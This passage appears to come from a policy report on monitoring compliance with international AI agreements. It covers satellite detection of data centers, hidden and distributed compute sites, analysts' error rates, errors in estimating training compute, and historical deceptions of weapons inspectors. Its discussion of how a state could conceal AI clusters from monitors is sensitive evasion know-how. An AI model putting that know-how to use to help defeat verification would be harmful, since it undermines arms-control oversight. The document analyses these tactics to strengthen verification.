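Many of the data centers that the program correctly flags would have nothing to do with AI. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW, about 400 between 10 and 100 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 in total above 0.1 MW. Monitors who lowered their limit from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would have had roughly 20 to 55 times as many real data centers to sort through, and there are more data centers now. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from the others.

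The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual", because it would require a large collection of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program can already recognize large sites in a prepared sample, but searching a whole country is much harder.

### Sites that someone is hiding

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is actively hiding facilities, monitors can't rule out ones with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult, and they say the whole range is very uncertain because few people have studied it.

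*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares a few kinds of places to hide AI data centers and examines the seabed most closely. A training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents there would need 150 to 200 MW. Supplying the power and removing the heat would be feasible, but repairs would be a serious problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 H100s on land, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians do much of this maintenance by hand, which would be extremely difficult underwater. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

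The study concludes that underground sites and data centers inside ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely than underwater ones. Technicians can reach the machines, and deliveries and staff attract less attention than a large operation at sea. These sites may be easier to detect than a seabed cluster once they are running, but their construction is harder to spot.

Construction is generally the best time to catch a hidden site, because builders are clearing land and suppliers are delivering heavy equipment. If an agreement begins after construction ends, that chance is gone. Analysts can search old satellite images, which are often cheaper and easier to get than new ones, but only if they know roughly where to look. They might learn that by accident. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that social media posts, news reports and suppliers'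 records could reveal the construction of a hidden data center. They also expect a well-hidden site with a security-conscious operator to be hard to find through satellite images and open sources.

A cheater could also divide the work among many small sites instead of using large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that training methods that need less communication between chips are making this more practical. Each site would have few staff and might be too small to identify in satellite images. But a hundred small sites probably involve at least as many landlords, electricians and suppliers as one big site, and any of them might reveal the work.

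### Falling compute needs

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, at the edge of detection, could quickly break the stricter proposed limits on training runs, but the looser ones would be practically out of its reach. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a numerical cap on the total calculations in a training run. The strictest sets it at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. Running at 30 percent of its theoretical peak speed, the site would reach 10²⁴ in about two days and 10²⁵ in less than three weeks, but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷. The strictest proposal would also monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

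Developers also need less computing every year to reach the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips now, the number needed after *t* years is:

chips needed = 100,000 ÷ 6ᵗ

The number of chips needed falls sixfold a year, so it drops tenfold, to 10,000, in about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). A project that needs a very large data center in December 2026 would therefore fit into a barely detectable one by about March 2028. After another 1.3 years it would need only 1,000 chips, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

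The calculation assumes that the pace continues and that the training run takes the same time. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the first drop would take about two years instead of 1.3. Efficiency gains also help everyone else, so a secret cluster of 10,000 chips in 2028 would not by itself put a country ahead of rivals with millions. The shrinkage matters most for an agreement meant to prevent anyone from having a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen. Koopmanschap and Barten say that such an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, eventually below the size of site that monitors can find.

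### What stays hidden at a known site

Some researchers doubt how much analysts can learn from satellite images, even about a data center whose location is known. In late 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that such images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, replies that images are still valuable for checking visible equipment and construction progress, and for broadly estimating capacity. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show the planned rack layout, which could help analysts estimate the site's eventual size.

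Evidence since then favors the Federation on power capacity. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment were close to the permit figure in Omaha and fairly close to SpaceX's own figure for Colossus 2. Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips, whose type analysts have to infer from purchases or company statements. They are also right that pictures don't show how much power a site is using, since the cooling estimate gives only a maximum. The Federation largely agrees with the skeptics about finding unknown sites, and describes satellite images as poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch.

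Analysts can know a site's capacity without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power there, but gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, but Google also rents out much of its computing capacity and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much capacity the main developers use in total, but the tenants of a particular building are often secret. This would matter for any agreement that limited each developer separately, since a developer could exceed its limit by using another company's data centers.

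The outside of a building also does not show whether the chips inside are training a model. Pilz and Heim found that data centers used only for AI training were uncommon, and that companies typically ran finished models on the same clusters that trained them. A large training run produces distinctive network traffic as the chips exchange results, but that traffic stays inside the data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the traffic that leaves is modest and intermittent, so even a government that intercepted it might learn little.

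Unreleased models are harder still to detect. A finished model is a set of files that a developer can store and use in the building where it was trained, with no new construction for a satellite to photograph. Monitors might learn about it from a leak or from its effects. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for signs of forbidden AI use in a country's economy, science or military. Those signs would appear only after the developer had used the model, and they would be ambiguous, because a burst of scientific results could also come from more funding, better researchers or a model that the agreement allows.

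## Errors analysts make when nobody is deceiving them

Analysts also misread genuine evidence. These errors matter because forgeries add to them, and because monitors who often misjudge honest material will struggle to tell deception from a routine mistake. Epoch AI expects most of its data center power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but that range covers only the measurement of sites it has already identified. It doesn't cover the earlier step of deciding what a picture shows, where the group made its worst error, at Fairwater.

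### How accurately people read images

Very little research tests people on the kinds of sites that arms control analysts study. Hanham (2016), then at the James Martin Center (CNS), described a plan for volunteers to study images of suspected weapons sites while a team at the center analyzed the same sites, to see whether the volunteers did better than the experts. The project ran until 2020 with hobbyists, experts and novices, according to CNS's *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020). It was the right experiment for this question, but most published accuracy figures come from people mapping land, counting birds and identifying animals.

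Even in disaster relief, where people often label damaged buildings from aerial pictures, there was no known attempt until recently to measure how far those labels agree with each other or with inspections on the ground, according to *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025).

The land-mapping studies mostly compare novices with experts. In *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping*, non-experts and experts outlined types of land on the same satellite images. They agreed on 75 to 92 percent of the area, depending on how the researchers combined the experts' votes. The highest figure came from the strictest rule, which probably kept only the areas where three experts agreed, and those are likely the easy ones. When non-experts marked an area as built up, the experts agreed 90 percent of the time, but when they marked it as grass, the experts agreed only half the time.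 An analyst looking for data centers can therefore expect to recognize a building, but will probably make more mistakes telling a chiller from a cooling tower.

Students who estimated how much of each scene in Tanzania was farmland often disagreed. They chose among four levels, and *Validation of Automatically Generated Global and Regional Cropland Data Sets* reports that they agreed completely on 48 percent of scenes. They differed by one level on another 33 percent, possibly because those scenes were close to a boundary between levels. On 4 percent of scenes, one student saw no farmland and another saw a great deal.

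Counting cooling fans at a data center is similar to counting birds in aerial pictures. *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* compared volunteers' and experts' bird counts. The volunteers' total was 91 percent of the experts', but only 81 percent of the birds' locations matched. In single image tiles, the two counts of ducks differed by as many as 25. Some misses and false sightings had evidently canceled out. An estimate of a site's cooling capacity can likewise be nearly right even if the analyst has misread several units.

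Experts also disagree with themselves. In *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, 27 experts classified 40 wildlife photographs, then classified them again ten weeks later. On average they changed seven answers, and none gave the same answers throughout. The photographs came from cameras on the ground and showed species that are hard to tell apart, so the rate wouldn't carry over to satellite images. But the study suggests that an analyst who confirms their own earlier reading of an unclear image adds less evidence than a second analyst who hasn't seen the first one's answer.

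Almost all these studies measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the researchers treat the experts as correct. If the experts share a misconception, the figures don't reveal it.

The evidence on verifying online material is also thin. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 undergraduates judge real websites. The fact-checkers quickly left each site to see what others said about it, and reached better conclusions in less time. Many of the historians and students stayed on the page and trusted its professional look. The sample was small, but the result suggests that even people with general expertise in handling sources need practice in checking websites.

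### What analysts expect to see

Expectation can change how experts judge the same image. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case several years earlier. They told the examiners, falsely, that the prints came from a famous misidentification. Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Five people are too few to estimate an error rate, but all of them were experienced professionals.

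Leading questions may have a similar effect on satellite image readers. In *A national-scale land cover reference dataset from local crowdsourcing initiatives in Indonesia*, volunteers saw an image and had to say whether it showed a given type of land. For shrubland, the majority said yes to 4,715 of 4,730 images. Experts had labeled 89 of those 4,715 and agreed with the crowd on only 30 percent. The researchers warn that this overlap is small, and no comparison group saw the images without a suggested answer, so the volunteers may simply have been bad at recognizing shrubland. Still, the result is a reason to avoid asking analysts whether an image shows a data center.

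People searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images, similar to baggage X-rays, for a tool. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent did, because they got used to answering no. An analyst checking thousands of warehouses for one hidden data center is also looking for a rare target. Monitors could measure this effect by adding images of known data centers to the ones analysts check and counting how many they miss.

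### Tunnels, silos and Iraq

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most outside estimates were in the low hundreds. Karber's students had spent three years collecting Chinese military writings, online posts and satellite images about the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. China's military had said it had dug about 5,000 kilometers of them, and Karber argued that a network that size implied a large arsenal.

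The tunnels were real, but they were poor evidence for the number of warheads. A country with only a few missiles has an especially good reason to dig long tunnels, because they keep an attacker from knowing where the missiles are. The *likelihood ratio* (how much more probable evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) was therefore close to one.

Other evidence pointed strongly against the claim. Three thousand warheads, at a typical four kilograms of plutonium each, would need 12 metric tons, and independent experts thought China had made about two. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the Chinese sources for the high warhead numbers to an internet essay from the mid-1990s. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s.

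Ten years after Karber's estimate, open-source analysts found a real and very large expansion of China's missile silos. Korda (2026) explains in *Eyes in the Sky* that his colleague Hans Kristensen at the Federation of American Scientists used a short video on Chinese state television to locate a missile training area in the desert, where silos were being built under inflatable domes. Within a month in the summer of 2021, several researchers used the domes to find three more fields with room for 320 silos, more than double the number that Russia operates.

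Some Chinese commentators said that the first of these fields was a wind farm. The claim had some basis, since that part of Gansu province has many wind turbines, and both kinds of site consist of holes at regular intervals in a desert. Analysts settled the question by comparing the new sites with the training area. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* had already described 11 silos there, a few kilometers apart under tents or bubbles, and the new fields had the same covers. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finding. Fairwater's fans, by contrast, were hard to interpret, partly because the design was new and analysts had no similar building to compare it with.

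The analysts had also underestimated how many silos China would build. In early 2021 the Federation thought that China might build "a couple of new silo clusters" elsewhere, and said that even if China doubled or tripled its 18 to 20 silos, it would have only a fraction of the American or Russian number. That was sensible given the 16 silos in a training area and China's history of keeping a small arsenal, but it was out of date within months. Forecasts of a rival's AI program could fail in the same way, because analysts who have seen only the pilot project don't know how many more like it the rival has ordered.

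Analysts also couldn't tell from the silos how many missiles China had. More than four years later, the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded over 100 of the silos. A new data center can similarly be partly empty while its owner waits for chips.

Open-source analysts have estimated the American warhead stockpile accurately. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads when the government declassified the number for the first time, and it was 5,113. But the United States publishes defense budgets, answers information requests and had exchanged data with Russia under treaties. Analysts have no comparable paper trail for China, and they had none for Iraq.

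Analysts make these errors even when they have secret sources. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted the nuclear program. Deception was partly to blame. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had invented mobile biological laboratories, and somebody had forged documents about uranium from Niger. But a presidential commission that investigated the failure also found, in its 2005 report, many mistakes that deception didn't cause.

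Analysts studying satellite images noticed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots that resembled vehicles Iraq had once used with chemical weapons, and they concluded that Iraq was moving such weapons. The trucks could just as well have been there in case of fire. The analysts also believed that activity at the depots was increasing, but the United States had begun to photograph the depots more often, and more photographs would have shown more trucks even if nothing had changed. Data center analysts can make the same mistake when they start buying weekly images of a site they used to check every few months.

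Analysts also misjudged aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets, and the dimensions matched a rocket that Iraq already made. Most of the agencies gave that comparison too little weight.

Analysts' expectations help explain these errors. Intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterward they were determined not to be fooled again. When inspectors later found nothing, many analysts took it as a sign of good concealment. Analysts looking for secret data centers could make the same mistake. If they treat both finding a site and finding nothing as evidence of cheating, their search can't clear anyone.

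### Estimates of training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time.

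Outsiders have three main ways to estimate this number, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. If they know about the hardware, they calculate:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, usually 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. OpenAI said that training its 2020 image model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. At 30 percent utilization, the training took about 8.1 × 10²¹ calculations.

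If analysts know the model's size and how much text it processed, they can count the operations instead:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

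Outsiders usually don't know the size of the leading closed models or the hardware used to train them, but they can estimate training compute from test scores. They plot scores against training compute for models where both are known, fit a curve, and read off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. If the developer has found a more efficient way to train, the model scores higher than its compute would predict, so the estimate is too high. Epoch AI advises fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency, but analysts can't easily know how efficient a secret method is.

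Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) shows how much models' scores can differ for reasons other than pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and learns from its results. An analyst using these scores to estimate pretraining size could easily have concluded that o3 had the bigger pretraining run.

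Epoch AI states the uncertainty in its estimates, giving them 90 percent ranges of 3, 10 or 31 times in either direction. Its figure for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports and so has the widest range, which spans a factor of nearly a thousand. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half of the models in the dataset have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

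Individuals have filled some of the gap. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he worked through what Kaplan's statement would imply and lowered his guesses to about 25,000 H100s' worth and roughly a quarter as many calculations.

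Hardware accounts for only a factor of two in that fourfold correction. The other factor of two comes from arithmetic precision, since an H100 can do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training and now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, could still be off by a factor of two.

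Outsiders can't yet check Kaplan's statement, though Ritchie notes that companies have to know these figures for regulatory reporting. The statement also covers most of the models, not all. Nesov thinks the largest, which Anthropic sells as Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10²⁶ calculations.

If Kaplan is right, the error matters for monitoring because it made secret projects look harder than they are. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, it would take about six and a half months to do 10²⁶ calculations in 8-bit arithmetic, or 13 months in 16-bit. That much computation may be enough to train a model like some of this year's leading ones, if the project also has Anthropic's methods. Developing those methods takes many experiments, though, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the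 most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI also projected from its estimates that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027, which would be too many if its estimates for other developers are as inflated as those for Anthropic.

### How errors spread

Repetition can make a single estimate look like a consensus. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated how many servers ChatGPT needed, which implied about 2.9 watt-hours of electricity per question. The researcher Alex de Vries used that number in a journal article, and the International Energy Agency and others repeated it, but the repetition added no evidence that it was right. In early 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation with newer chips and more realistic assumptions, and got about 0.3 watt-hours. A few months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average at 0.34. Some of the difference may reflect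 better hardware, and Altman didn't explain how he got his number.

Companies sometimes correct such figures privately. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic then told him that it wasn't and that it had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added a note, and Willison (2025), a programmer with a popular AI blog, quoted it. Kaplan described the same kind of overestimate 21 months later.

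Limited formal training makes these errors more likely. Korda says that it can take years to learn where and what to look for, and that most analysts outside the intelligence agencies, himself included, are largely self-taught. He worries about "reckless or incorrect analyses" by people without training in quality control. The rewards also favor striking claims. The silo discovery deservedly led to stories in hundreds of news outlets, but an analyst who spends a month establishing that a suspicious building is a cold-storage warehouse has nothing newsworthy to report.

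The *Washington Post* reported in November 2011 that Karber's tunnel study had prompted a congressional hearing and circulated among senior Pentagon officials before its release. About a week later, Kulacki published on his organization's blog his account of where the warhead numbers came from.

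## Past deceptions of foreign monitors

Governments have often deceived foreign observers, and in many cases historians now know who believed the deception, for how long, and how the truth came out. The wartime cases are the best documented, because both sides soon learn the truth in battle. Peacetime cases, in which a government hid a weapons program from the rest of the world, are closer to the problem of monitoring AI, but they are fewer and generally lasted much longer.

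### How often deception works

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study for MIT's Center for International Studies, lists 68 strategic operations between 1914 and 1968 in which one side surprised the other, tried to deceive it, or both. Whaley counted an attack as a surprise if the victim had not predicted it, and he counted attempts at deception whether or not they fooled anyone.

Whaley's main table covers 67 of the cases, of which 49 involved both deception and surprise, 11 surprise alone, and seven deception alone. Surprise therefore accompanied 49 of the 56 attempts at deception, or 88 percent. The former CIA officer Richards Heuer gives 91 percent for the same study (Heuer, 1981, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*), but that doesn't match the counts in Whaley's table. Whaley also collected 47 smaller, tactical operations, in which surprise accompanied 25 of 28 attempts at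 deception, nearly the same rate.

The rate of surprise without deception is much harder to work out. Whaley chose his strategic cases because they involved surprise or deception, so all those without deception involved surprise by definition. He added 53 battles with neither, but only as examples. Across all three groups, surprise occurred in 74 of 84 operations with deception (88 percent) and 30 of 83 without it (36 percent). If he had included 200 battles with neither instead of 53, the second rate would have been 13 percent.

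The 88 percent is probably too high as well. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley says he had known beforehand that only six of his cases involved deception. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was a good way to find tricks that historians had overlooked, but it meant he searched hardest where deception was likely to have succeeded. A ruse that the enemy never noticed would have left less trace in the histories. Forty of the 67 cases also come from the Second World War, so a few deception staffs account for a large share of the evidence.

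According to Heuer, 79 percent of Whaley's cases exploited the target's preconceptions. He attributes this to people needing more evidence to recognize something unexpected than something expected, and explaining away whatever doesn't fit. In one of his examples, the British had caught and turned a German spy, and wanted the Germans to distrust him so that their other double agents would look more reliable. They had him behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans went on trusting him.

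This also helps explain why leaks didn't save the victims. Whaley found some warning in every case. In ten of them, detailed attack plans reached the victims in advance. The victims believed all five fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they judged only one of the ten correctly, when guessing would have averaged about five. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that people who worry about forgery can reject genuine evidence. Heuer suspects that this mistake is common and that historians seldom study it. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an attack. He made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty 16 months later.

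Telling analysts to be more suspicious may do little good. Heuer argues that a suspicious analyst will throw out the evidence that seems out of place, which in a successful deception is the true evidence. He recommends writing down several explanations, including an innocent one, listing what an observer would see if each were true, and then checking what is missing. Whaley advised studying the fakes. He noticed that intelligence staffs deleted dummy tanks and camps from their maps after identifying them, although a map of the dummies alone might have shown what the enemy wanted them to believe.

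### The Allied deception before Normandy

In 1944 the Allies wanted the German army to expect the main invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest England, and to keep expecting it there after the Normandy landings. They invented divisions in southeastern England, broadcast radio traffic for them, built dummy camps and port installations, and sent false reports through captured spies. The most valuable double agent, Juan Pujol García, claimed to have at least 27 informants, none of whom existed. The British were also decoding German messages, so they could tell which stories the Germans believed.

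According to *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* (Osprey Publishing, 2019), an extract from an atlas by the historian Steven Zaloga, German army intelligence's last estimate before the landing counted 79 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were about 38. The Germans had correctly located about 27 of the real divisions, but they had also counted more than 40 that did not exist.

The Germans had few ways to check. Allied fighters kept most of their reconnaissance planes away, and their recent prisoners, taken mainly in Italy, knew little about forces in Britain. Some German analysts came closer to the truth but had little influence in Berlin. The navy's western command doubted agents' reports of shipping in the southeast and correctly placed most of it around Portsmouth and farther west. The air force noticed that Allied bombing of bridges was cutting off the Normandy area.

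Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. In a report reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, General Eisenhower said he could not overemphasize the "decisive value" of the threat to Calais, which kept the German Fifteenth Army away from Normandy. According to HistoryNet, the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the army probably couldn't have arrived in time anyway, and that the Germans had expected Calais from the start. Her argument about the campaign's outcome is strong, but it doesn't show that the Germans saw through the deception, and their count of 79 divisions suggests that they hadn't.

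Nobody exposed the Allied deception about the 1944 Normandy landings while it mattered. According to the British official *History of the Second World War*, Germany began sending reinforcements to Normandy from the Pas-de-Calais at the time of the American breakout in late July, about seven weeks after the landings. Zaloga writes that German leaders expected further landings well into August.

### The Soviet bomber display

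Western governments learned much about Soviet weapons by watching parades, where the Soviet Union chose what they saw. A briefing for the US National Security Council on April 27, 1955, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), reported that observers had seen as many as ten of the new heavy jet bombers flying in formation at parade rehearsals, compared with one at the previous year's parade. Analysts had expected series production to begin only in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 heavy bombers in service by mid-1957. They now concluded that the program was substantially further ahead than they had thought.

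In mid-June a CIA brief, *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955), noted that Moscow had apparently adopted a "surprising new policy" of seeking publicity for its aircraft. At a Soviet air force display near Moscow in July, observers mistook repeated passes for additional aircraft, though accounts of the flights differ. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the same ten bombers, of two types, flew past the reviewing stand six times. In a more common version, ten bombers of the type that NATO called the Bison flew past, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so that observers counted 28.

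The display deceived people who were already worried. Supporters of American air power had been calling for more bombers since 1948, and the April briefing shows that analysts had raised their assessment before the July display. Afterward, some analysts extrapolated a Soviet production rate from the number of aircraft they thought they had seen. In 1956, Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

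Photographs from the CIA's U-2 spy plane, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, ended the episode. Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, the U-2 made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The US Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100 Bisons. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says that the photographs proved the claim wrong, and analysts found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases in the pictures. The Soviet air force could choose which aircraft flew over a reviewing stand, but it didn't have enough Bisons to fill nine bases.

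The correction took about 13 months and stayed secret. Eisenhower knew the gap was imaginary, but he couldn't publish the photographs to prove it because he did not want to reveal the flights.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The following year the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and used it to expand its weapons research. Some of its institutes also did real civilian work, which made the cover more convincing. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

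The Soviet biological weapons program came close to exposure in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly the next year, but it had no access to the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American institutions to present their explanation, and some American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up its own biological weapons.

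An insider discredited the cover story far more than the accident had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, about 16 years after the organization was founded. American and British officials privately pressed Moscow and got permission to visit four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, including chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the program in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped prepare the cover stories, moved to the United States and described the program in detail.

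Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line. This settled the cause of the outbreak 13 years after it happened. The same evidence was available in 1979 to anyone who could go door to door.

Satellites photographed many of these sites, but the program depended on work done inside the buildings. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

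### Iraq's enrichment program

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. The agency's inspectors regularly checked the fuel at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear center, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings at the same site. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that the safeguards system largely missed the program until 1991.

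Intelligence agencies also missed much of Iraq's nuclear program. They knew that Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts, but its largest enrichment effort used giant magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used that method for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned it soon afterward as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

David Kay, who led several inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later described how Iraq had disguised the magnet plant at Tarmiya. The plant needed a lot of electricity, and analysts would normally have looked for a substation beside it. Iraq instead ran underground cables from a substation of about 150 MW several kilometers away. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a larger military zone. Iraq was also building a second plant for the same purpose at Ash Sharqat, and it made the two look different so that identifying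 one wouldn't help anyone recognize the other.

When the air war began in January 1991, the coalition had two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites connected with the program. The program was exposed mostly because of the war, since Iraq had to accept intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about the magnets, and laboratories reportedly found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreigners Iraq had held hostage at nuclear sites. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of trucks loaded with the equipment. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment program, which had lasted about nine years.

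Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear monitoring has long concentrated on the production of uranium and plutonium, which usually requires large plants or releases detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Iraq is an awkward case for this approach because analysts saw the large plant at Tarmiya but did not understand what it was. The discovery led to broader inspection rights. Allison and Herzog note that detection has generally improved this way, in bursts after a crisis.

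### India's nuclear test preparations

In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. But Indian scientists learned from the confrontation what the satellites could see.

When India's new government ordered nuclear tests in the spring of 1998, the team at Pokhran did most of the heavy work at night and put the machines back in the same places before dawn. Scientists wore army uniforms and traveled under false names. India had dug some of the shafts years earlier, so it had much less work to hide than it would have had at a new site. Indian ministers gave no hint of the plan to a senior American delegation that visited Delhi in mid-April.

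India set off three devices on May 11, about five weeks after the order, and announced it the same day. According to press reports at the time, a satellite had photographed signs of preparation some hours earlier, but no analyst looked at the pictures until after the explosions. Two American analysts, Vipin Gupta and Frank Pabian, had already located the test site using commercial images and published documents, but the intelligence agencies had no reason to watch it closely that week.

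The governing party's election platform had publicly promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. A review led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, found that analysts had assumed Indian politicians would reason as American ones would and put off the promise. The United States lost its chance to pressure India as it had in 1995, and Pakistan carried out its own tests before the end of May.

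### Syria's disguised reactor

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001 with North Korean help. It resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which analysts knew well from satellite images, so the Syrians changed its outline with thin outer walls and a flat roof. They drew cooling water from the river through buried pipes, so the site needed no cooling tower. They also left out the fences and air defenses that usually surround an important military site.

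American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007, Israel showed American officials photographs taken inside it, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed parts of a North Korean-type reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, after about six years of concealment.

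Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and put a new building on top. In October, after press reports had given a rough location, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, identified the site on commercial satellite images. The images had been on sale before the attack, but nobody outside the intelligence services had known which building in the Syrian desert to examine.

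International inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria maintained that the building had been an ordinary military one. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. In 2025, 18 years after the bombing, the agency reported uranium particles at a related location.

### How the deceptions ended

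| Case | What the deceiver faked or hid | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy, 1944 | Agents' reports, radio traffic, dummy camps | About seven weeks after the landing | Events: no second landing came |
| Soviet bombers, 1955 | Number of aircraft at a public display | About 13 months | New sensor: the U-2 |
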